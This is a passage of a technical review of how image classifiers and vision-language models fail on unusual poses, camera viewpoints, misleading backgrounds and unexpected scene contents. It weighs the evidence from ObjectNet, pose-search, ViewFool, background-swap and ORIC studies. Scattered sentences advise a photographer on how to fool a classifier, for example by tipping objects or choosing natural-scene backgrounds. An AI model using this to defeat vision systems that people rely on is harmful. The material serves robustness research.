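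Newer networks gained about one point on ObjectNet for each point they gained on ImageNet, so the gap did not close. People named the objects correctly about 95% of the time in a small test. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, had a top-1 accuracy of 29% overall. Its accuracy was between 60% and 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, but below 5% for plates, pitchers and French presses.

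The photographs are easy in other ways. Most objects are near the centre of the picture, and little hides them. Hidden objects are therefore a less likely cause of the drop, but dim rooms, cheap phone cameras or unfamiliar objects could still explain it. MIT CSAIL notes that many photographs come from outside the United States and show, for example, ripe oranges that are green. The makers used two further tests to argue that the controls were the main cause.

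### How much each control contributes

The first test compares results across rooms, rotations and viewpoints. The makers ranked the conditions separately for each class, then averaged the best results over all the classes, then the second-best, and so on. For ResNet-152, the gap between the highest and lowest averages was about 15 percentage points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. The makers argue that the averages would have been nearly equal if the conditions had made no difference.

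But some difference between best and worst appears by chance. A class with 160 photographs has about 40 per room. Suppose that the network is right 29% of the time in every room, so that the room has no effect at all. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is then

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

On average, the best of four such scores is about two standard errors above the worst, so the ranking would show a gap of nearly 15 points even if the room did not matter. This gap is smaller for classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong, so the average over all classes would be somewhat lower. The same calculation gives a gap of about 10 points for the three viewpoints. Each rotation has only about three photographs per class, which is too few to rank the rotations reliably.

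Room and viewpoint may still have an effect, but the published gaps probably overstate it. Someone who repeats the test can use half of the photographs to choose the best and worst room for each class, and the other half to measure the difference. Chance can still affect which rooms are chosen, but it no longer inflates the measured difference.

The makers report that accuracy mostly returns to its usual ImageNet level when they keep only the conditions with higher scores. This impressed one reviewer because it seemed to rule out causes such as lighting. But choosing conditions by their scores raises accuracy partly by chance. In their reply to the reviewers, the makers instead say they chose photographs with the same biases as ImageNet's, and that the networks then did as well as people. That would be stronger evidence, but they do not give the scores or explain how they matched the biases.

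### Retraining on ObjectNet's own photographs

For the second test, ObjectNet's makers set aside their rule against tuning, retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photographs, and tested it on others. They reasoned that if the network had failed because of the cameras or the kinds of objects in ObjectNet, a few examples should be enough for it to adapt.

| Photographs per class for retraining | Top-1 accuracy, 113 shared classes | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
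|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. Even with 64 photographs per class, or half of ObjectNet, accuracy on the shared classes rose by only 21 points, from 29% to 50%. MIT CSAIL calls this improvement slight, which understates it, but half of the answers were still wrong.

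ObjectNet's makers concluded that data alone would not solve the problem. Their test doesn't support such a general claim, because they retrained only the network's last layer. That layer can combine existing features in new ways, but it can't create a feature for the underside of a chair. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which studies networks trained on much larger collections, is a better test. A very large ResNet reached 36.0% on ObjectNet after training on the usual 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, and 58.7% after training first on a far larger collection called JFT-300M. A small ResNet improved only from 30.8% to 37.6%. More data therefore helped a great deal, but mainly when the network was large. Later models have scored much higher.

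### Whole scenes or single objects

In the best-known objection to the results, Borji (2020) points out in *ObjectNet Dataset* that ObjectNet's makers speak of "object detectors" but tested classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture instead of finding and labeling each object in it. If a banana lies on a table next to a mug, only "banana" counts as correct in ObjectNet, so a classifier that outputs "mug" gets no credit even though the picture contains one. ImageNet pictures more often show a single object from close up.

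Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave six networks only the part inside the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when he gave the same networks the whole photograph. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. However, his scores for whole photographs were lower than ObjectNet's published scores, perhaps because he prepared the pictures differently, so part of this gain may come from a low starting point. Accuracy on the cropped photographs was only 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores. He kept these estimates in the peer-reviewed version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021).

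*Big Transfer (BiT)* used the same boxes with a different set of networks. Cropping raised top-1 accuracy by only 4 to 7 points, excluding one network whose score for whole photographs appears to be a misprint. The table shows how much of the original drop would remain under each estimate.

| Comparison | Gain from cropping | Left of the drop of 40 to 45 points |
|---|---|---|
| Borji, cropped against whole photographs | 20 to 30 points | At least 15 points |
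| Borji, cropped photographs against published scores | 10 to 15 points | 25 to 35 points |
| *Big Transfer (BiT)*, cropped against whole photographs | 4 to 7 points | 33 to 41 points |

The 15-point figure comes from adding the largest gain to the best published score, so it is a lower limit rather than a likely value. The last row assumes that the older networks would gain as much from cropping as the newer ones did. Together, the estimates suggest that well over half of the drop remains. Borji agrees that the networks do badly on ObjectNet even when given only the object.

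Not all of the accuracy recovered by cropping comes from correcting a mistake. Cropping removes other objects that a classifier could reasonably name, but it also removes most of the room, which is one of the things ObjectNet was designed to vary. If a classifier recognises a hammer only after someone crops out the bedroom, the bedroom may have misled it. Cropping also makes the object larger in the network's input. To separate these effects, a photographer could clear away the other objects, leave the room visible and take the picture from the same distance.

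Object detectors also have trouble with these photographs. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested two detectors on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Their average precision, which also depends on how well they locate the object, was 23.9 and 20.3, compared with 51.2 and 49.1 on COCO, the collection of everyday scenes on which they were trained. These drops probably overstate the detectors' difficulty, because each photograph has only one labeled box, and a detector that correctly finds a second object of a listed class can lose points. Where several chairs stood around a table, the box covered all of them, while a detector would normally mark each chair separately.

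### Biases that random assignment left in

Random assignment can remove bias only from the properties that are randomised. ObjectNet contains only objects that people keep indoors and can move by hand, so the results may not carry over to vehicles, animals or street signs. The dataset's creators could not ask workers to paint, cut or damage anything, so the objects keep their typical colours and materials, and a classifier can still use yellow as evidence for a banana.

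The app also let workers choose, among other things, where in the room to put the object and what else to leave in view. A NeurIPS reviewer criticised the lack of control over clutter and over how much of the object is hidden. ObjectNet's makers agreed that a later version should control both.

Even the assigned properties are not completely random in the finished set, partly because some objects are harder to turn than others. A worker can easily lay a mug on its side but may not manage to balance a bicycle on its handlebars. The published distribution of rotations shows those the app assigned, and the makers expect the actual poses to be less even. Rejecting half of the photographs may also have removed some conditions more often than others. An object's pose therefore still gives a little information about what it is.

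Random poses also introduced hands as a new cue. Workers often had to hold an object to keep it at an odd angle, and people hold some objects more often than others. Borji noticed that many of the safety pins, the easiest class for almost all of his networks, were in somebody's hand. Hands hid part of other objects, such as socks and shovels. Borji also found some wrong labels, and pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, such as padlocks and combination locks. Errors on those pictures have little to do with pose or place.

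ObjectNet's makers argue that these leftover biases matter less than the three they controlled, because retraining on ObjectNet's photographs would have let the network learn them, but it helped little. They also think removing more biases would probably have reduced accuracy further. Neither argument is based on a test of a particular cue. A simple test for hands would be to have the app also randomly choose whether the worker holds the object or props it up.

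## Searching for poses that a classifier misreads

ObjectNet's app assigned rotations at random, so many of its photographs show poses that classifiers handle well. Researchers can search for only the difficult poses by rendering a 3D model of the object in thousands of poses and recording how the classifier labels each image. They still have to photograph a real object in the poses the classifier mislabels to find out whether it mislabels the photographs too.

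### The objective and three ways to search

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, developed this method for ImageNet classifiers. They used a renderer, a program that draws pictures of 3D models. They kept the lighting, background and camera position fixed and changed only the object's pose, which is described by six numbers. Three are angles: yaw turns a car on the spot, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. The other three move the object sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera.

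Let w stand for the six numbers, R(w) for the picture that the renderer draws, and fₜ for the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong label t. The search looks for the pose

w* = the w that makes fₜ(R(w)) as large as possible

If the object is a street sign and t is "spatula", w* is the pose in which the classifier is most confident that the sign is a spatula.

Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to search. Random search draws a new pose each time and keeps the best. The method of finite differences instead works out which way to turn the object. It changes one number slightly up and slightly down, renders both poses, and compares the classifier's loss L, which falls as the probability of the chosen label rises:

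slope for wᵢ ≈ (L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)) / h

Here h is 0.001. Once the search has a slope for every number describing the pose, it moves the pose a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A differentiable renderer gives the slopes directly. An ordinary renderer can't, because a pixel switches abruptly from background to object as an edge crosses it. The differentiable renderer blends the two, which lowers picture quality somewhat.

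For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that an earlier random search had produced most often. Each attempt started from the most promising of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps. The table gives medians.

| Search method | Tries that reached the chosen label | Confidence in that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

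The slopes from the differentiable renderer were noisy. Its lighting and picture quality also differed, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. The lead of finite differences is smaller than it looks, because each step takes more rendering. Alcorn and colleagues wrote each angle as a sine and a cosine, so a pose takes nine numbers and each step needs 18 renderings, compared with one for random search. Someone who would be happy with any wrong label has little reason to use more than random search.

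### Thirty objects on a plain background

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were things one might see in a street. They placed each on a plain background in the average colour of ImageNet's pictures, so that only the object could affect the label. They used Google's Inception-v3 classifier, which labels 77% of ImageNet's photographs correctly. It was right on 83% of the ordinary views, 36 for each object, so the 3D models were easy enough to recognise.

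They then rendered three million random poses of each object, a million at each of three light levels. The classifier labeled the median object correctly in 3.09% of its poses, and the mean over the 30 objects was about 7%. The jeep was lowest, at 0.29%, and the umbrella highest, at 49.88%. Across all 30 objects, the classifier gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels.

Inception-v3 did far better on objects that look much the same from every side. In the same kind of search, it mislabelled only 4% to 5% of the pictures of three soccer balls. It mislabelled about half of the pictures of a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, but often with a sensible label such as "golf ball".

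Alcorn and colleagues also measured how small a change can cause an error. They took 100 correctly labelled poses of each object, changed one of the six numbers at random 100 times, and recorded how often the label became wrong and the smallest change that made it wrong.

| What changed | Labels that became wrong | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
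| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Height in the picture | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

The angles in the last column are measured from starting poses found by the random search. Many of those poses were already odd, and the classifier may have only barely recognized the objects in them, so tilting an upright bus by eight degrees may not be enough to fool it. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that five newer networks were still right 91% to 100% of the time when upright objects were turned by ten degrees. The middle column is more useful to a photographer, since it suggests that tipping an object over works better than turning it on the spot.

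### How the range of poses affects the 3.09%

The 3.09% depends heavily on which poses are counted. Alcorn and colleagues sampled each angle uniformly from the full circle, so a car was as likely to be on its roof as on its wheels. Only about one sample in 18 shows the object within 30 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll. They also sampled the distance uniformly from a wide range. In a second renderer, which they set up to match the first, the distance ran from 2 to 30 units, while their ordinary views were 4 to 8 units away. If the main experiment used the same range, almost four-fifths of the samples were farther away than any ordinary view, and at 30 units the object covered about a fourteenth of the area it covered at 8. Near-upright poses at 8 units or less would then make up only about 1% of the samples. The object could also be anywhere in the frame as long as its centre was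 visible, so the edge of the picture must often have cut off part of it.

Small size and odd angles cause more errors together than either does alone. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) found that, for most networks, multiplying the accuracy on turned objects by the accuracy on shrunken ones predicts the accuracy on objects that are both well. As a made-up example, a network that is right on 60% of turned objects and 50% of shrunken ones would be right on about 30% of objects that are both. The soccer balls show that distance alone need not cause errors, but most objects, unlike balls, look different when turned.

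Strict labels also lower the figure. The eight objects below 1% are all cars, vans or trucks, and ImageNet has many classes of these. A jeep labeled "pickup" counts as wrong, although few people would say the classifier had been fooled. The 3.09% is a fair figure for one very wide range of poses, but it does not measure how often a classifier fails on the views people normally see.

### Transfer to other models

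A misleading picture transfers if it also misleads a model that wasn't used to find it. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and tested them on two other ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%.

These high rates are weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. A pose that had fooled Inception-v3 was therefore hardly more likely to fool AlexNet than any other pose. The wrong labels are better evidence, because 27.7% of ResNet-50's errors and 10.1% of AlexNet's had the same label as Inception-v3's, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 possible labels.

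The test on YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO, included poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got right as a control. For the 13 objects that YOLOv3 could detect well, it failed on 19% of these poses, compared with 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong. Some of that difference may come from the object's apparent size, because Inception-v3 tended to be right when the object was close. Results also varied widely between objects. Among the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong, YOLOv3 recognised the jeans in 70% but the school bus in only 0.3%.

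### From rendering to photograph

To test how well renderings can stand in for photographs, Alcorn and colleagues made 116 matched pairs. For each pair, they found a photograph of the real object online, erased the object with Photoshop, and put a 3D model in its place in the same pose. In 56 of the pairs, the photograph showed the exact product that the 3D model represented, such as a particular model of Mercedes. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the rendering the same top label in 71% of these 56 pairs. In the other 29%, the labels differed even though the pose and background matched, so some poses that mislead the classifier in renderings will probably not mislead it in photographs.

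They also collected 150 photographs from the web that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each object, and rendered the objects in the same poses. When the photograph looked unlike those in ImageNet, Inception-v3 mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings too. When it looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, Inception-v3 labelled about 45% of the renderings correctly. The 98.3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Inception-v3 mislabels nearly all odd renderings of these objects anyway. The test also starts from misread photographs, whereas a photographer needs to know whether a pose that misleads the classifier in a rendering will also mislead it in a photograph.

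In the simplest and most direct check, Alcorn and colleagues filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles. For each object, they found frames that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence, without using a 3D model. They don't say what share of the frames these were.

A lack of similar poses in the training photographs would explain such errors. For a selection of misread poses, Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs of the same class for the five most similar pictures, and none resembled the misread poses. But they measured similarity with AlexNet's internal features, and AlexNet also misreads these poses, so the search could have missed a match.

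### Real objects at set angles

Leung and colleagues used a drone to photograph real objects from known directions. The drone flew around each object, stopping every 45 degrees, and took 30 pictures at each of the eight stops. A flight took about five minutes, and the drone cost about 200 dollars. The dataset, OOWL500, has 120,000 pictures of 500 objects in 25 classes, with green screens behind the objects so that the background gives no clue to their class.

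The objects stay upright and the camera only circles them, so none of the views is bizarre. Three types of ImageNet classifier (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet), adapted to the 23 classes that the two datasets share, still averaged only 33% accuracy on the drone's pictures, compared with 79% on ImageNet's. People scored 87% on the drone's pictures and 88% on ImageNet's.

Some of that drop comes from the drone shaking as it hovers, which blurs some pictures or leaves them badly exposed. To separate this effect from that of the angle, Leung and colleagues began with a correctly labelled picture from the direction where the classifiers were most accurate and replaced it with another. When the second picture came from the same direction, the classifiers were right 80% to 90% of the time, so shake alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. When it came from the worst direction, accuracy was more than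 50 points lower than from the best one. Choosing the best direction by its scores inflates this gap a little, but with 20 objects per class and 30 pictures of each view, chance can't account for much of it.

### Camera positions from a reconstructed scene

Photographers seldom have an accurate 3D model of the object they are photographing. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) build one from photographs using a neural radiance field, a small network that learns to render a scene from new positions after training on about 100 pictures of it. They then search by moving the camera instead of the object, within limits that keep the object recognisable.

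Two practical problems shaped the method. Nobody can hold a camera at exactly the computed position, and a flaw in the reconstruction may be what fooled the classifier. Dong and colleagues therefore search for a whole range of bad viewpoints rather than the single worst one. They look for the distribution p of viewpoints v that maximises

average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ × H(p)

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. H(p) is the entropy of p, which grows as p spreads out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without that term, the viewpoints had a standard deviation of about 5 degrees in yaw. With λ at 0.01, the standard deviation was about 22 degrees, which makes the viewpoints much easier to match with a handheld phone.

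Computing gradients through the reconstruction would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one small picture. Dong and colleagues instead estimate them by rendering 50 sampled viewpoints at each of 100 steps, or 5,000 pictures per object. This needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs.

They first tested the method on 100 digital objects. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 correctly classified about 80% of the ordinary views used in the reconstructions.

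| Pictures | Errors of ResNet-50 | Errors of ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints within the limits | 54% | 48% |
| Central viewpoint from the search, drawn from the reconstruction | 98% | 92% |
| The same viewpoint, drawn from the original object | 91% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues call the pictures in the last row real, but since these objects were digital, the pictures were apparently renderings too. In the first row, where the camera was kept within sensible limits, random views misled ResNet-50 about half of the time, compared with the 97% implied by Alcorn and colleagues' figure of 3.09%. Transfer was also less complete. Viewpoints found with ResNet-50 misled nine other networks at rates from 60% to 90%, and two transformers had the lowest rates.

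The real-world test used eight objects, including a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe and an orange. Dong and colleagues photographed each with a phone, ran the search, filmed the object from around the computed position, and classified 100 frames of each video with ResNet-50. The model mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, but none for the orange, which, like the soccer balls, looks much the same from every side. It labelled the school bus a "harmonica" and the pineapple a "plate". It also labelled one frame of the keyboard "space bar", which is arguably correct because a space bar is part of a keyboard.

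Frames from one video are nearly identical, so the result is effectively seven objects out of eight. Dong and colleagues did not film the objects from random positions for comparison. If the digital objects are a guide, random positions would have misled the classifier for about four of the eight. The search therefore probably helped, but the sample is too small to show by how much. They also tested four more objects without the white paper that had simplified the background, and found misleading viewpoints for all four. The classifier labelled a traffic light a "canoe" and a street sign a "cinema".

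*ViewFool* also introduces a test set, ImageNet-V, with 10,000 renderings of the 100 digital objects from viewpoints that mislead ResNet-50. Most of 40 classifiers scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of these objects, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. *ViewFool* treats an object's misleading viewpoints as a single cluster, but Ruan (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, argues that an object can have several clusters and that the search is slow. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, search for several clusters at once and use the results to train classifiers.

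### More training data

By 2022, networks trained on far more pictures were available. Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on ObjectPose, their set of 27,540 renderings of 17 objects. They rotated each object about one axis at a time and rendered it against two suitable backgrounds and a plain one. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower than for the same objects upright, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

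The type of network and the way it was trained made little difference, but more training data helped. A large EfficientNet trained on 300 million pictures had the smallest drop in accuracy. A much smaller version trained on the same pictures did no better than many networks trained on less data, so network size mattered too. Every network did worst when the object was rotated 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture, which can point one end of a long object at the camera and hide its length. That angle is a good first choice for anyone trying poses by hand.

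Accuracy fell much less on photographs. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 pictures in ten classes from CO3D, a collection for which workers had filmed everyday objects while walking around them. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a later test set of mostly ordinary views, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. Walking around an upright object evidently produces few very difficult poses. The drop on OOWL500 was 46 points, but the older networks, the blur and the low resolution in that test probably explain much of the difference.

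Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022), in *Objaverse*, ran a similar test on a far larger scale. They rendered some 47,000 3D objects in 12 random orientations each and had several CLIP models, which match pictures with words, choose among about 1,200 categories. The best CLIP model was right on 32.9% of the pictures, but it was right in at least one orientation for 52.1% of the objects. Deitke and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the CLIP models depend on standard views.

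A model with 12 tries at each object is more likely to get at least one right, whatever the pose. If it were right 5% of the time by luck, it would be right at least once for 46% of the objects. If the model never recognised 48% of the objects but still got 32.9% of all pictures right, it recognised the remaining objects in about 63% of their random orientations. For many of the objects, then, the artist's style or the long list of similar categories may have been a bigger obstacle than the pose.

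### Vision-language models on unusual poses

Models have improved most at naming a single object in an odd pose. Ollikka and colleagues rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and in unusual poses, and had each model choose between the correct label and a wrong one that an EfficientNet had favoured. That EfficientNet had misread almost half of the unusual poses.

| Model | Upright | Unusual pose |
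|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The two Gemini models did about as well as people. A model that guesses between two labels is right half of the time. If a model guesses only when it doesn't recognise an object, a score of 67.1% means it recognised only about a third of the objects, and GPT-4o's 84.8% means it recognised about 70%. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because answers other than the two labels counted as wrong.

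GPT-4o was also 18 points less accurate on the poses that had fooled EfficientNet than on the others, while the gap was under 5 points for both Gemini models. Poses found with an old classifier may therefore still mislead some vision-language models. Ollikka and colleagues can't tell whether Gemini did so well because it could compare the two labels with the picture or because it was trained on different data. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the low scores in the table are a poor guide to how newer models perform.

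A small test suggests that later models also judge orientation better. *VISTA* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o on ten digital household appliances and 58 of their parts. Given six views of each appliance and twelve of each part, GPT-5.4 identified the front correctly in 63 of the 68 cases and GPT-4o in 38. GPT-5.4 identified the top correctly in 96% of cases and GPT-4o in 91%. Judging orientation is a different skill from naming the object, but a model that can't tell which way an appliance faces would have trouble correcting for an odd pose.

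According to *OneScene-Bench* (2026), both open and proprietary vision-language models struggle to match an object across different views of a scene and to notice when two views contradict each other. A photographer can therefore give such a model a harder test with two pictures taken from very different angles than with one picture of an object on its side.

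## Placing objects among misleading surroundings and written labels

A photographer can also mislead a classifier by leaving an object in an ordinary pose but moving it to an unusual place or putting a cue for another class near it, such as a bird feeder. A handwritten word can have the same effect on models trained on captioned pictures.

### Animals at unfamiliar locations

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera-trap pictures in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* to measure how much a new place affects a classifier. Biologists fix these cameras in one spot, and heat or movement triggers them, so nobody frames the picture and the background at each location hardly changes. The study used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes such as bobcat, coyote and bird.

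Beery and colleagues fine-tuned an Inception-v3 classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures from ten of the locations. They tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

| What the classifier received | Errors at familiar locations | Errors at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
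| Only the box, best answer from each burst of pictures | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations in all three tests. Cropping narrowed the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that the scenery caused much of it. But cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large picture.

Locations differ in more than scenery. At night, some of the cameras use infrared light and others a white flash. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same collection to test a newer model, also mentions blur, plants that hide part of the animal, and animals very close to the lens. Each location also has its own mix of species, so a classifier could learn to treat a particular clearing as evidence of a bobcat. This would be dataset bias even though no photographer chose the view.

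Beery and colleagues also tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, on pictures of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

### Swapping only the background

The beach picture shows different cows, at a different distance and in different light, so the beach is only one possible cause of the error. Any misleading photograph found on the web has this problem, and so does ObjectNet's room effect, which is measured by comparing different photographs. To isolate the effect of the background, an experimenter has to show the classifier the same object twice and change only what is behind it.

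In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues used a program to cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, then pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. The objects came from nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle. In one version of the test set, each new background came from another picture of the same class, so a dog might appear on the background of another dog picture. In a second version, the background came from a picture of a random class.

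Both versions show the same object and have the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class. The table gives results for two ResNet-50 networks, one with the usual ImageNet training and one trained only on ImageNet pictures of the nine classes.

| Test pictures | Usual ImageNet training | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
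| Original pictures | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the first network, accuracy fell by 20 points between the original pictures and those with random backgrounds. It fell by 14 points even when the background came from the right class, so the background's class accounts for only 6 of the 20 points. For the second network, the background's class accounts for 14 points.

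Across the networks tested, this gap was 6 to 14 points for those with the usual ImageNet training and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. The true effect is slightly larger, because a random background comes from the object's own class about one time in nine. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the networks with the usual training relied less on the background. They tested whether the finer classes or the larger number of pictures was the reason, and found no support for either.

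They also report that their models needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. This figure is probably too high, because it counts every picture that a model got right in its original form and wrong with a random background, including those it got wrong because of the cutting and pasting.

Training a network on pictures with random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone dropped to about 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. The network did somewhat worse on the original pictures, where the background is a useful clue.

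A photographer can make the same comparison without cutting or pasting, by keeping the object, camera and lighting fixed and changing only the backdrop.

### Which backgrounds mislead most

Random backgrounds are a weak test of how well a photographer can mislead a classifier, because a photographer can choose the background. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's.

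That figure comes from trying many backgrounds on every object, but some individual backgrounds misled classifiers on many objects. The most effective background from the insect pictures made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, though most of the insect backgrounds had a much smaller effect. This network was trained only on the nine classes, and networks trained that way relied more on backgrounds, so the same backgrounds might mislead an ordinary ImageNet classifier less often.

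Bersch, Tran and Roig tested whether a less related background harms classification more in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026). They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the gaps, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure how closely an object was related to a background, they compared the weights that ten classifiers use for the object's class and the background's class. Classes with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, count as closely related.

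Accuracy fell as the distance grew for all 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP models. The drop between the closest and the most distant backgrounds was 9 to 19 points. The effect Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 is therefore still present in a much wider range of models, although the two drops are not directly comparable.

People's sense of which objects and backgrounds belong together may be a poor guide to choosing a misleading background. When Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between object and background by the meanings of the class names instead, the relationship between distance and accuracy looked quite different. Natural scenes caused most of the loss in accuracy, while some backgrounds with buildings or household things even raised accuracy as the distance grew. A photographer who wants to mislead a classifier might therefore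 try a beach or a forest before an unusual room.

The researchers also examined the internals of one vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches. In some of its errors, many patches still pointed to the correct object. More often, the patches held little evidence of the object, and these errors explained most of the drop. The cow and camel example, in which the background outweighs unchanged evidence from the shape, describes only some of the failures.

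### Unexpected objects and missing ones

Hosseini and colleagues found that misleading surroundings can make small vision-language models miss objects that are present and report ones that are absent. Larger models make both errors too. In an example from *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 missed a train in a picture of an office and reported a sports ball in a picture of a baseball field without one.

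ORIC has 1,000 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,000 with the answer "no", all about COCO's pictures of everyday scenes. Li and colleagues did not stage or alter any pictures. They looked for difficult questions about existing ones, using a different method for each answer:

- **Present but unexpected.** They divided the labelled objects in a picture into a larger and a smaller half by area. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and asked whether each smaller one was likely to be there. If GPT-5 answered "no", the smaller object could become a question.
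- **Absent but expected.** They used CLIP to find the most similar other picture, then ranked the absent objects by how well their names matched it. The highest-ranked objects became questions. For one kitchen scene, the top choice was an oven.

Li and colleagues checked 300 of the questions by hand and found errors in 2%. They tested 18 large vision-language models and two object detectors that can search for any named object. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy averaged over the two kinds of question.

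| Model | Present objects overlooked | Absent objects reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 13% | 79% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28% | 18% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 19% | 32% | 75% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 62% | 8% | 65% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8% | 45% | 73% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 37% | 19% | 72% |

(The figure of 13% for GPT-5 follows from its overall accuracy and its share of "yes" answers. The recall printed for its "no" questions would give 11%, but does not fit those two numbers.)

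The balance between the two errors partly reflects how readily a model answers "yes", which a tester can notice only by looking at both columns. GLM-4v answered "yes" to fewer than a quarter of the questions, so it missed many objects and reported few absent ones. Llama-3.2-11B never answered "yes", so the fact that it reported no absent objects isn't evidence that it resists misleading scenes.

In a small test of whether these errors come from the surroundings, Li and colleagues kept 50 pictures and their correct answers but asked about different objects. For a picture of a baseball field, for example, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle. The accuracy of four models fell from 96–100% to about 60% or less, where guessing would give 50%.

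Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the fall because the pictures were identical. But the questions were about different objects, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be small or partly hidden. In ORIC's full set, the objects that are present also come from the smaller half of those in each picture. When Li and colleagues compared objects of similar size, GPT-5 found 84% of the large ones in ORIC, against 94% in an older test with less surprising objects. Size alone does not explain the errors, but ORIC isolates the effect of context less well than a background swap does.

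Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind about other COCO pictures. The model produced eight answers to each question, and the training rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. Accuracy on ORIC rose from 79.6% to 82.9%. Most of the gain came from questions about absent objects, which the model wrongly reported as present 10% of the time, down from 15%. It still missed 24% of the objects that were present, compared with 25% before training.

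The questions allow a shortcut because objects that fit the scene are always absent and objects that do not fit are always present. A model could therefore improve by learning to give the opposite of the answer it expects from the scene. This shortcut probably does not explain the whole gain, because the trained model also improved from 87.5 to 90.5 on AMBER, a test that does not choose objects in this way.

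### How models learn to read labels

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned pictures. Training raises the similarity score between each picture and its own caption, and lowers the score between that picture and other captions. If a book cover's caption repeats the title, the model can match the two by reading the cover, without recognising anything else in the picture.

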